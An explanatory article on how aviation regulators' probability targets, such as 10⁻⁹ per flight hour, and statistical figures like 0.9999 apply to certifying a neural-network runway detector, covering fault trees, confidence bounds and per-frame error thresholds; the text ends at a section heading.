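# Certifying safety-critical neural networks: what targets such as 0.9999 mean and how regulators treat them

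## Aviation safety targets and learned components

Certifying a safety-critical neural network means satisfying a regulator that the system relying on it is safe enough to enter service. Civil aviation is the usual test case because its rules attach numbers to safety. A failure that would destroy an airliner may occur, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Researchers and engineers working to put neural networks into aircraft have tried to turn such targets into pass marks for the network itself, often written as 0.9999 or "one in a billion". But regulators set the aviation targets with machinery in mind, and they assess software through a separate process that has no numerical target. Neither approach suits neural networks well, because they are software but their errors look, from outside, much like mechanical breakdowns.

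An aircraft may carry passengers only after a public authority certifies that its design meets the authority's safety rules. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the agencies publish guidance recognising acceptable ways of showing compliance, rather than dictating exact practices. Professional bodies such as SAE International, RTCA and EUROCAE write the technical standards that the guidance refers to. These standards are not legally binding in themselves. A manufacturer agrees with the agency on which standards to follow, and must then produce the evidence of compliance.

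### A frozen runway detector

A neural network might, for example, find the runway in an image from an aircraft's camera. Its input is the image, represented as a grid of numbers, and its output might be the positions of the runway's four corners. The network computes this output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They gather a large set of images on which people have marked the runway, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the marked positions.

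When training ends, the developers freeze the network's structure and weights, so the installed version always gives the same answer for the same image. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) expected the first networks in commercial aviation to be frozen in this way. Their report, *AFE 87*, came from an industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. They recommended that any version retrained on data from service be certified again before it flies. A network that kept learning in the air could come to differ from the one the regulator had approved.

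The detector also needs a stated operational domain, the conditions under which it has to work. Durand and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of these conditions, covering locations, weather, time of day and types of runway, with the proportion in which each should occur. Good results on dry tarmac in daylight are not evidence that the detector works in snow at dusk.

Conventional aircraft software starts from written requirements. DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. They must also be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement. Tracing in both directions supports the claims that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else.

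The runway detector's requirements cannot be traced to its code, for two reasons. First, nobody can write the requirements in full. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that neither text nor a conventional model can describe every way a runway may look, given the range of weather, light and sensor bias. Developers therefore use images, perhaps millions of them, hoping that the data will complete the specification. Second, the network's code is a short, general program for multiplying and adding, which could detect dogs in photographs if loaded with different weights. The detector's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything in a requirement. There may be millions of weights, and as Durand and colleagues point out, different subsets come into play for different images, so nobody can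 follow the effect of one weight through to the output.

One fix is to trace the weights to the training images and the images to the requirements. The safety argument then depends on the data, and Redman and colleagues doubt that the data can support it. A training set may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the aircraft will meet. A reader can infer something about safety from an ordinary specification, but a set of training images offers no comparable assurance about images outside it.

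### Severity and allowed probability

Aviation's numerical safety targets apply to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, caused by one or more failures, in a particular phase of flight and under particular conditions. Losing all cockpit displays while flying in cloud is one example. A cracked solder joint in one of the displays could contribute to that loss, but the rule sets no target for the crack itself.

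Section 25.1309 of the US standards for transport aeroplanes requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". The accompanying advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numerical values for such terms.

| Severity | Typical effects | Term in the rule or guidance | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No requirement |
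| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Of the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | Of the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew no longer reliable, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Of the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
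| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The allowed probability falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity. For minor conditions the figure is only a reference, and manufacturers do not have to calculate anything. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, a revision of the European specifications for large aeroplanes, sets the same limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Its only difference is that it sets no upper limit on "probable".

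The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict a condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, for a total of 120 million hours. A condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.12 times on average, so the chance that it never occurs is nearly nine in ten. This roughly matches the verbal definition of an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

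The FAA treats these limits as approximate. It lets a calculated result exceed the limit by a factor of two for remote conditions and a factor of three for the two rarer classes, and allows more case by case, because component failure data are seldom precise enough to justify a stricter test. A calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore be accepted as "of the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The circular also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however low the failure's calculated probability. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can happen. According to the FAA, meeting the numerical guidelines provides some evidence of compliance, which may or may not be enough, so engineering judgement is also needed.

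### Where one in a billion comes from

Early airworthiness codes specified what designers had to build, down to the guards on chain sprockets. Aircraft certification began to use probability because these rules stopped working. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) attributes the change first to the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s, whose many interconnections made their safety hard to judge by inspection, and then to Concorde. Authorities began to specify a level of safety and left designers to show that they had reached it.

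The derivation of 10⁻⁹ in EASA's text has four steps:

1. Historical evidence put the rate of serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour.
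4. An aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and each receives an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Only the first two steps are empirical, and both use round figures. The FAA traces them to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s and describes the tenth as a rough estimate. Vincent starts instead from about four accidents per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, so in Vincent's account the target of one per ten million was a deliberate improvement on the record, whereas in the regulators' account it matches the record. The two accounts may be based on different accidents over different years, but both arrive at the same power of ten, which suggests that the final figure depends little on precise statistics.

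The third step is a policy choice. Someone could reasonably have asked for a tenfold improvement, or accepted a small deterioration in return for some other benefit.

The fourth is a convention adopted for convenience. Nobody can tell whether a design meets a limit on the total until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. The British authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical for Concorde, whose standard had set only the combined limit of 10⁻⁷ and no figure for individual catastrophic conditions. For its later general requirements, it assumed that there were no more than a hundred such conditions and split the allowance evenly among them. EASA says that the hundred was assumed "arbitrarily", the same word used in the older European text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*.

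The limit for each condition is based on a hundred catastrophic conditions, so an aircraft with more could exceed the original target even if every condition met its own limit. With twenty conditions, each exactly at the limit, the combined probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within the target. With five hundred, it would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the target. The count depends partly on how finely an analyst divides hazards. Even with a hundred conditions at the limit, the hypothetical fleet above would have twelve catastrophic system failures in its 120 million hours. No regulator would be content with that, and the FAA states that the values are neither goals nor expectations for accident rates.

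The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has not changed the values since. According to the circular, it keeps them because aircraft designed using fail-safe design, qualitative judgement and calculation together have proved acceptably safe in service. This justification depends little on how the values were originally derived. It is a reasonable argument for the combined approach, but it does not establish 10⁻⁹ by itself as a measure of acceptable risk, and it gives little support for applying the figure to a new kind of component without the rest of the approach.

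### How targets reach a piece of software

Two SAE documents describe how to turn a safety target for the aircraft into requirements for its parts. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers the accompanying safety analyses. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the aircraft's functions, identify how each could fail, and grade the effects by severity. They then do the same for each system. In a preliminary assessment, they check whether the proposed design could meet the resulting targets, and in a final assessment, they check whether the design as built meets them.

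The main calculating tool is the fault tree, which traces a failure condition down to the combinations of component failures that would produce it. A combination of independent failures is far rarer than any one of them. In a simple example from the FAA, a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the part it backs up fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Together they produce the catastrophic condition at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers can estimate each factor separately from service records of similar parts and multiply them, so they don't have to observe the pair for a billion hours.

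Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The circular treats failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Two runway detectors with the same weights, given the same image, will make the same mistake, so a fault tree that multiplied their error probabilities would understate the chance that both fail.

The hazard assessment produces development assurance levels as well as probabilities, and for software the levels are what matter. Each function receives a level from A to E according to the worst effect of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Engineers then assign a level to each item of hardware or software, taking into account how far the surrounding design contains its failures. In a notional hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failure to detect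 the runway counts as major, so the function is level C. They pair this level with a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, or a success rate of 0.9999, which is their own illustration and not a regulator's figure.

Under DO-178C, the software level determines how much work the developers must do and how much of it someone independent must check. At level C, the tests must execute every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, the developers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. The standard's requirements don't apply to level E software.

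These measures find untested and unneeded code, which makes them valuable for hand-written logic. A neural network's code satisfies them easily because it contains few branches, and a handful of images will exercise every branch whatever the weights are.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

No one in this process estimates how often the software will fail. Redman and colleagues state that safety assessments treat software's contribution only qualitatively. The practice rests on the usually unstated assumption that work at the assigned level gives enough confidence to rule out a design error that contributes to the hazard.

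The reason is that software does not wear out as pumps do, with a failure rate that engineers can observe across a population. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and shows itself whenever the triggering inputs arrive. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause failures but does not count as one. For simple systems, developers used to find errors by testing exhaustively. In complex or highly integrated systems that may be impossible, because there are too many states to test or nobody can enumerate them. The circular therefore allows development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work to establish, "to an adequate level of confidence", that errors have been found and corrected.

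Meeting level A therefore does not show that an item fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. The level and the probability are easy to confuse because charts of the scheme, including one that Durand and colleagues reproduce, commonly put "catastrophic", "10⁻⁹" and "A" in the same column. A catastrophic classification sets a probability limit on the failure condition and separately requires the strictest level of work on the software involved. That level is set before most of the software exists, based on the harm its failure could do, and no later step in DO-178C measures failures per hour. Testing alone could not establish a failure rate that low either. Redman and colleagues accept the older argument that it cannot practically provide the confidence that safety-critical software needs.

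When a safety assessment gives a figure of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a system with a lot of software, that figure covers the hardware failures and other events in the fault tree and is calculated assuming the software is correct. It also excludes human error, since the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew mistakes.

Redman and colleagues judge that existing techniques have been very effective at limiting design errors in conventional software, and that this arguably justifies the qualitative treatment. But that track record comes from software that people wrote against explicit requirements and that other people could read, and a trained network has neither property. The 2020 report concluded that no available technique gave an equivalent level of confidence in learned software, and that the existing guidance was necessary but insufficient.

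Vidot and colleagues expected that networks trained before installation would need no change to the regulations, which require systems to perform their intended function safely under foreseeable conditions. They found a gap in the standards used to show compliance with those regulations. Developers can still apply DO-178C to the program that runs the detector and to the ordinary code around it, but little of the DO-178C process applies to the weights.

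Unlike conventional software, the detector will misread some fraction of images even when every part of it works as built, and developers can estimate that fraction on images they kept out of training. Durand and colleagues therefore propose that the applicant compute a probability of failure over the operational domain, in addition to following the software process for the assigned level. They do not look inside the network, and they compare their approach to the qualification of hardware. A learned component would then need a failure probability, which no other airborne software has needed, and someone would have to decide whether to state it per image, per approach or per hour, and how much confidence to place in it.

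## What a figure such as 0.9999 can refer to

The success rate of 0.9999 in Durand and colleagues' analysis means that the detector may miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. The same figure has quite different meanings in other work on neural networks. The table lists five of these meanings, using as an example a version of the runway detector that also labels each image "runway" or "no runway".

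| What is 0.9999 | A correct sentence | A common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability per use | On a random approach within the operational domain, the detector finds the runway with probability 0.9999. | It fails once in 10,000 flight hours. |
| Confidence level of a bound | The procedure behind this bound gives a bound that holds at least 9,999 times in 10,000. | The detector is right 9,999 times in 10,000. |
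| Share of perturbed inputs with the same output | Of the slightly altered copies of this image, 99.99% get the same label as the original. | The label is correct for 99.99% of images. |
| Test-set accuracy | The detector labelled 9,999 of these 10,000 test images correctly. | It will label 99.99% of images in service correctly. |
| The network's own score | For this image, the network gave the label "runway" a score of 0.9999. | The chance that the image shows a runway is 0.9999. |

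A fault tree needs the failure probability per use, p, which is one minus the success probability. The field now widely accepts that a program can have such a probability, even though software fails systematically, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause a failure or when they will arrive. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) give this reason in *Confidence* and recall that some software experts used to argue otherwise, on the grounds that systematic failure does not involve chance. For the frozen detector, the uncertainty lies in which images the aircraft will encounter.

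p therefore depends on both the detector and its operational domain. Suppose the detector misses the runway on one dusk approach in 100 and one daylight approach in 100,000. If 1% of approaches are at dusk, p is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If 20% are, p is about 2 × 10⁻³, even though the network's weights are the same.

Test-set accuracy is the proportion of correct results in a sample. A detector that makes one error on 10,000 test images has an observed error rate of 10⁻⁴, but a detector with a true error probability p as high as 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ would make at most one error in about one such test in twenty. The test images may also differ from those in service. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists poor relevance to real deployment among the weaknesses of testing.

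Robustness figures come from altering an image slightly and checking whether the output changes. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) defines a network's score at an input x₀ as the probability that a random input x, whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, gets the same label as x₀. This definition does not use the correct label, so a detector that labels a photograph of a motorway "runway", and does the same for every altered copy, scores 1.

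A network's own score is part of its output. Many classifiers give each possible label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1, and choose the label with the highest number. Training raises the score of the label marked as correct for each training image, but it doesn't guarantee that labels with a score of 0.9999 are right 99.99% of the time. To find out, developers have to collect many images that received this score and count the errors.

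*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) illustrates how easily these quantities can be confused. It proposes that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and that developers then use a sampling tool to bound the system's "true failure rate". Its worked example is a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians, with δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the tool starts from images that the network classifies correctly, alters them, and estimates how often the alterations change the answer. A network that missed one pedestrian in twenty on unaltered images could pass, because the missed images never enter the calculation. The result is also a share of images, whereas the target is a rate per hour. Elsewhere in the paper, δ is a threshold on the network's score. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen set of alterations would mean certifying a flawed measure rather than operational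 safety.

### Why a bound needs two numbers

Nobody can observe p directly. A claim about it from test data therefore takes the form of a pair: a limit on p, and the confidence level C of the procedure that produced the limit. Two such claims might be:

- p is at most 10⁻⁴ per approach, with confidence 0.95.
- p is at most 0.05 per approach, with confidence 0.9999.

The figure 0.9999 in a brochure could mean that a runway detector's failure probability per approach is at most 10⁻⁴, with confidence 0.95, or that it is at most 0.05, with confidence 0.9999. A detector that only meets the limit of 0.05 may fail to detect the runway on one approach in twenty. The two claims also require different amounts of evidence. If n independent test approaches from the operational domain produce no failure, they support a limit of 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n) with confidence C, according to a formula in *R-BED* (2026),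 a framework for evaluating AI systems. By this formula, the first claim requires about 30,000 approaches without a failure, and the second requires 180.

The same 180 approaches would also support a limit of 0.017 with confidence 0.95. An applicant can always raise C without further testing by loosening the limit. In the extreme case, "p is at most 1" holds with complete confidence and no tests, so a high confidence level is meaningful only when the limit is stated with it. *R-BED* also notes that the 180 approaches are equally compatible with a detector that never fails, so the bound should not be read as a measurement of p.

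Aviation already has a rule that states such pairs, though for metal and composites rather than software. Pieces of the same alloy vary in strength, so a designer needs a value that nearly all of them exceed. Section 25.613 of the US standards, *Material strength properties and material design values* in the current eCFR, requires "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" where the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity. Where other members would safely take up the load, the consequence is less serious, and only 90% of the material must exceed the design value, again with 95% confidence.

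Until the early 1990s the rule referred to "A" and "B" values in a military handbook. According to the FAA's *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), an amendment replaced them with the stated levels of probability and confidence but did not prescribe a statistical method. One crude method is to test specimens and take the strength of the weakest as the design value. This requires 29 specimens for the 90% requirement and 299 for the 99% one, if nothing is assumed about how strengths vary. *R-BED* gives the same numbers for how many trials without a failure are needed to bound a failure rate below 0.10 and 0.01 at 95% confidence, because the arithmetic is identical.

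The precedent shows that a regulator can write both numbers into a rule and enforce them. The FAA also expects specimens to come from material made by production processes, and designers to account for the extremes of temperature and moisture that the aircraft will meet. The equivalent for a runway detector would be test images that match the operational domain, which are much harder to obtain. The 99% is modest compared with a 10⁻⁹ target, but it describes the strength of the material and not the chance that a wing survives a flight, because a weak piece breaks only if the load on it is high enough.

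### The 0.9999 in BaB-prob

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) is a recent method for checking whether a neural network's output keeps a stated property with at least a chosen probability when its input varies at random. In their experiments with image classifiers, Wang and Tsiotras add random noise to one image that the network classifies correctly. They then check whether the correct label still scores higher than one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 0.95.

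The method splits the problem into cases and adds up a probability for each. Exact calculation can take too long for large inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. An unlucky set of samples could produce the wrong verdict. For over 99.5% of the verdicts, their confidence that this has not happened exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁴, or 0.9999. These confidence values are slightly approximate, because the formula needs the true probabilities and they substitute the estimates.

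One of these results might mean, for example, that with confidence 0.9999, the correct label beats the chosen rival on at least 95% of noisy copies of a particular image, so up to one copy in twenty may still go wrong. The confidence applies equally to a verdict that the network does not have the property. Wang and Tsiotras also ran the method on untrained networks with random weights, and a verdict about one of those can have the same 0.9999 confidence.

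The figure therefore does not measure how often a network is right in service. Wang and Tsiotras tested each trained classifier on 30 images from its own training set, all of which it classified correctly. More samples would push the confidence closer to 1 without changing the network.

### Two readings of confidence

Statisticians disagree about what a confidence level means, and the disagreement decides whether anyone may put C into a risk calculation.

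On the frequentist reading, C describes the method. If many applicants test many detectors and each calculates a 95% bound, at least 95% of the bounds will hold. C is not the probability that p lies below the bound for any one detector, because p either does or does not. Katz and colleagues likewise describe the significance level of their own statistical test as the probability that the test rejects a true hypothesis.

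Suppose, for example, that 1,000 detectors come up for approval. For 900 of them p is just above 10⁻⁴, and for the other 100 it is practically zero. Each is tested on 30,000 approaches. About 45 of the 900 pass without a failure, which is the 5% that the method allows, and so do all 100 of the others. Nearly a third of the 145 that pass therefore do not meet the bound, even though the method performed exactly as its confidence level specifies.

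On the Bayesian reading, C is a degree of belief in the claim itself. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of p, and updates it as test results arrive. C therefore depends on the prior as well as the test. In the example, an assessor who knew how many poor detectors were in circulation would assign a probability of about 0.69 to a passing detector meeting the bound.

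The two readings are easy to confuse because the calculations often agree. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failure. They conclude with 99% confidence that p, the probability of failure on demand, is below 10⁻³, which they explain as a probability of 0.01 that p is larger. A frequentist calculation requires 4,603 failure-free demands for the same bound and confidence level. The Bayesian figure of 4,602 is so close because it can come from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before any testing, an assessor with that prior would give even odds that the system fails more than half the time. Few people think that of a system that has reached certification, and anyone with a different prior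 should reach a different degree of belief.

### How doubt adds to the failure probability

When C is a degree of belief, it combines with the limit on p to give the assessor's overall probability that the component fails on its next use. This work came from the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, where Littlewood, Bloomfield and Bishop studied confidence in dependability cases, which are documented arguments that a system is reliable or safe enough.

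Industry experts could not agree that the evidence for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s, supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Bishop and colleagues recall an argument that ran roughly as follows: the assessors are reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so they can claim 10⁻³ and cautiously treat it as true in the calculations for the whole plant. The researchers wanted to know when such an argument is valid.

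Bloomfield and colleagues derived the answer for an expert who will commit only to the claim that p is at most y with probability 1 − x, where x is the expert's doubt.

1. The overall probability of failure on the next use is the average of p over everything the expert believes possible.
2. To find the worst case, put each portion of belief at the highest value of p that the statement allows. The portion 1 − x goes at y, and the portion x goes at 1, where the component always fails.
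3. The average is then y(1 − x) + x, or x + y − xy.

If all we know is that p is at most 10⁻⁹ with probability 0.9999, then y is 10⁻⁹, the doubt x is 10⁻⁴, and the overall failure probability is bounded only by 1.00001 × 10⁻⁴. Almost all of that bound comes from the doubt, so a smaller y would barely lower it. Even with y at zero, the bound would still be 10⁻⁴.

The formula is symmetric in the claimed limit and the doubt about it, so two very different claims about the runway detector give exactly the same worst case. A limit of 10⁻⁴ held with probability 0.95 and a limit of 0.05 held with probability 0.9999 both give about 0.0501 failures per approach. An assessor who knows nothing about how the detector performs when the limit doesn't hold cannot rely on either claim for better than about one failure in twenty approaches.

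For the Sizewell type of argument, Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert needs 99.91% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or lower before treating 10⁻³ as true. To treat 10⁻⁵ as true, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a probability lower than 10⁻⁵. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

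Doubt also raises the overall figure under less pessimistic assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system as they learned more about it. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100, but the average over their beliefs was about one in 100 because they allowed a small chance that the system was much worse.

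### What further knowledge does to the bound

The worst case is unrealistic, because a component that reaches certification may be worse than its developers think but is very unlikely to fail every time. Any defensible knowledge about the bad case tightens the bound, often by a great deal. The next table applies the published formulas to the same claim, a limit of 10⁻⁹ held with probability 0.9999.

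| What the assessor also knows | Bound on the overall failure probability per use |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| p cannot exceed 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| p cannot exceed 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the claim | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The component has since handled 30,000 representative uses without failure | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Bloomfield and colleagues mention a cap on the error, such as being sure that the claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, but they consider it harder to defend. A fault in the data or the camera might make a neural network slightly worse than the tests suggested, or useless in some kind of weather. To defend a cap, an assessor would need a reason to exclude the second possibility.

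Failure-free operation is a better-founded remedy. A component that always fails cannot survive even one use, so each success lowers the worst-case value of p. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that p is at most 0.0005. The bound is 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after 50 demands without failure. It never falls below 0.0005, however long the run of successes, because the expert has given no reason to believe that p is smaller.

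The 30,000 failure-free uses bring the bound in the table down to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ almost entirely because the assessor already believes, with probability 0.9999, that p is at most 10⁻⁹. On their own, these uses would support only a limit of 10⁻⁴ with confidence 0.95. If the prior probability were 0.9, the same test would give a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, some 600 times higher. The reply therefore overcomes the pessimism of the bare formula, but the assessor must then justify the prior with evidence other than this test.

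Bishop and colleagues find a belief that the system has no faults more plausible than other strong priors. An expert might hold this belief about a very simple program with a formal proof of correctness. If 0.9 of the 99% confidence in their example is belief in perfection, 50 demands without a failure lower the bound to 0.00012, and further successes keep lowering it. This hardly helps a runway detector, since nobody expects it to be free of errors.

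Later work lets an assessor state several partial beliefs and finds the worst case consistent with all of them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) proves that this worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the beliefs become more detailed. Vaguer beliefs can require much more testing. To show with probability 0.99 that a system will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without failure. An assessor who specifies the same prior only in three broad ranges may need 46,861. With some specifications, no number of successes after a single failure is enough. Salako and Muhammad accept that the partial beliefs will strongly influence the conclusion for very high reliability targets, and that situations in which assessors can justify those beliefs still need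 to be found.

It is also hard to justify a belief of 0.9999 with an argument that has many parts, because doubts about the individual claims add up. If ten supporting claims share a total doubt of 10⁻⁴ equally, an assessor has to be 99.999% sure of each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), on structured safety arguments for the most advanced AI systems, finds the demands on each claim severe even for an overall confidence of 95%. It cites Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion that reliable absolute probabilities may often be unattainable in practice.

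## From an hourly target to a threshold for one network

Aviation safety rules limit how often a failure condition may occur per flight hour, but a runway detector's error rate is measured per image. To turn the rule into a threshold for the detector, engineers divide the allowance among the possible causes of the condition, account for the safeguards around the detector, and convert the result from a rate per flight hour to a rate per approach and then per image. Much of this is ordinary safety engineering, but it is harder for a neural network than for a pump because a network's errors tend to come in clusters and the conditions that cause them can also make the safeguards fail.

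In this example, an aircraft that lands itself flies for two hours on average and makes one approach per flight. During the last three minutes, its detector processes 10 images, or frames, per second, for a total of 1,800 frames per approach.

### From the hazard to the detector

1. **Grade the hazard.** Engineers ask what would happen if the landing guidance were wrong and neither a person nor another system detected it. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, studied a camera-based landing system built by the Swiss company Daedalean, in a joint project with the FAA. For an aircraft that lands itself, they class this condition as catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The limit for large aeroplanes is then 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.
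2. **Convert the limit to approaches.** At two hours per flight and one approach per flight, 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes 2 × 10⁻⁹ per approach.
3. **Divide it among the branches of the fault tree.** Wrong guidance could come from a hardware fault, from bad runway data or from a detector that puts the runway in the wrong place. Suppose the engineers reserve half the allowance for the detector's branch, which gives 10⁻⁹ per approach.
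4. **Take credit for the safeguards.** Suppose a detector error leads to wrong guidance only if a monitor misses it and a second guidance channel has also failed. If the monitor misses 1 error in 100 and the second channel fails on 1 approach in 1,000, the detector may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ ÷ (10⁻² × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁴ per approach.

The detector therefore has to succeed on at least 0.9999 of approaches, so it can fail on at most 10⁻⁴ of them. Other reasonable designs would lead to other limits. If the engineers gave the detector's branch a tenth of the allowance instead of half, the maximum failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵. If they kept the half but left out the second channel, it would be 10⁻⁷.

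The branch for bad runway data is realistic. On one of Daedalean's two test flights, the guidance was slightly inaccurate because the runway database held incorrect data, a problem that even a perfect network would not have prevented.

The threshold also depends on the detector's role. Balduzzi and colleagues also analyse a version of the system that only advises a pilot flying by day in good visibility. Because the pilot would see that the guidance was wrong and correct the approach, Balduzzi and colleagues class the same condition as major and assign the guidance function level C instead of level A. Major conditions are limited to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so with the same division of the allowance, the detector's branch may contribute 10⁻⁵ per approach. The monitor alone then raises the detector's threshold to 10⁻³.

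Durand and colleagues, at the California company Xwing, pair a major failure with 10⁻⁴, the figure in the self-landing example. The same threshold can therefore apply under a major or a catastrophic condition, depending on the system around the detector. Durand and colleagues add that EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient for certification.

The conversion back to flight hours depends on how many approaches the aircraft makes per hour. In the example, 10⁻⁹ per approach is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. With the same equipment, a training aircraft that makes six approaches an hour would have a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is over the limit. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by the three minutes of the approach gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of approach. That figure is correct, but it isn't comparable with the limit in the rule, which is an average over all the hours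 that the aircraft flies.

### From an approach to a frame

Suppose we estimate from tests that the detector's error probability is 10⁻⁴ per frame. The threshold is also 10⁻⁴, but it applies to a whole approach, which has 1,800 frames.

If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of at least one bad frame in an approach would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^1800, or about 16%. If a single bad frame could cause harm, the detector would miss the threshold by a factor of about 1,600.

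Landing systems usually do not steer by single frames. A tracker, ordinary software that combines detections over time, can ignore an isolated error. Suppose harm requires ten bad frames in a row, or one second of bad output. If errors are independent, the probability that any particular ten consecutive frames are all bad is 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a run could start at 1,791 different frames in an approach, so the probability of one occurring during an approach is about 2 × 10⁻³⁷.

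That figure is not credible, because the tenth frame shows almost the same scene as the first, with the same wet tarmac and low sun. A network that misreads the first frame will probably misread the tenth. If an error always lasts for the whole approach, ten bad frames in a row are as likely as one, and the probability is 10⁻⁴ per approach.

Harmful runs can be more likely when errors are shorter than the whole approach. If each error lasted three seconds, an approach would contain 60 separate opportunities for one, and the probability would rise to about 0.006. However the errors cluster, harmful runs can occur on at most 0.018 of approaches, because an approach contains 1,800 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.18 bad frames on average and each harmful run contains at least ten.

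| What causes harm, and how errors arrive | Probability per approach if p is 10⁻⁴ per frame | p per frame needed for 10⁻⁴ per approach |
|---|---|---|
| One bad frame; errors independent | 0.16 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ten in a row; errors independent | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.19 |
| Ten in a row; each error lasts the whole approach | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Ten in a row; each error lasts three seconds | 0.006 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
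| Ten in a row; worst possible clustering | 0.018 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the same aircraft and safety target, the required error probability ranges from about one frame in five to one frame in 18 million. A per-frame threshold is therefore of little use to a regulator without evidence of how long errors last and how many consecutive errors the rest of the system can tolerate.

### How errors clustered in Daedalean's system

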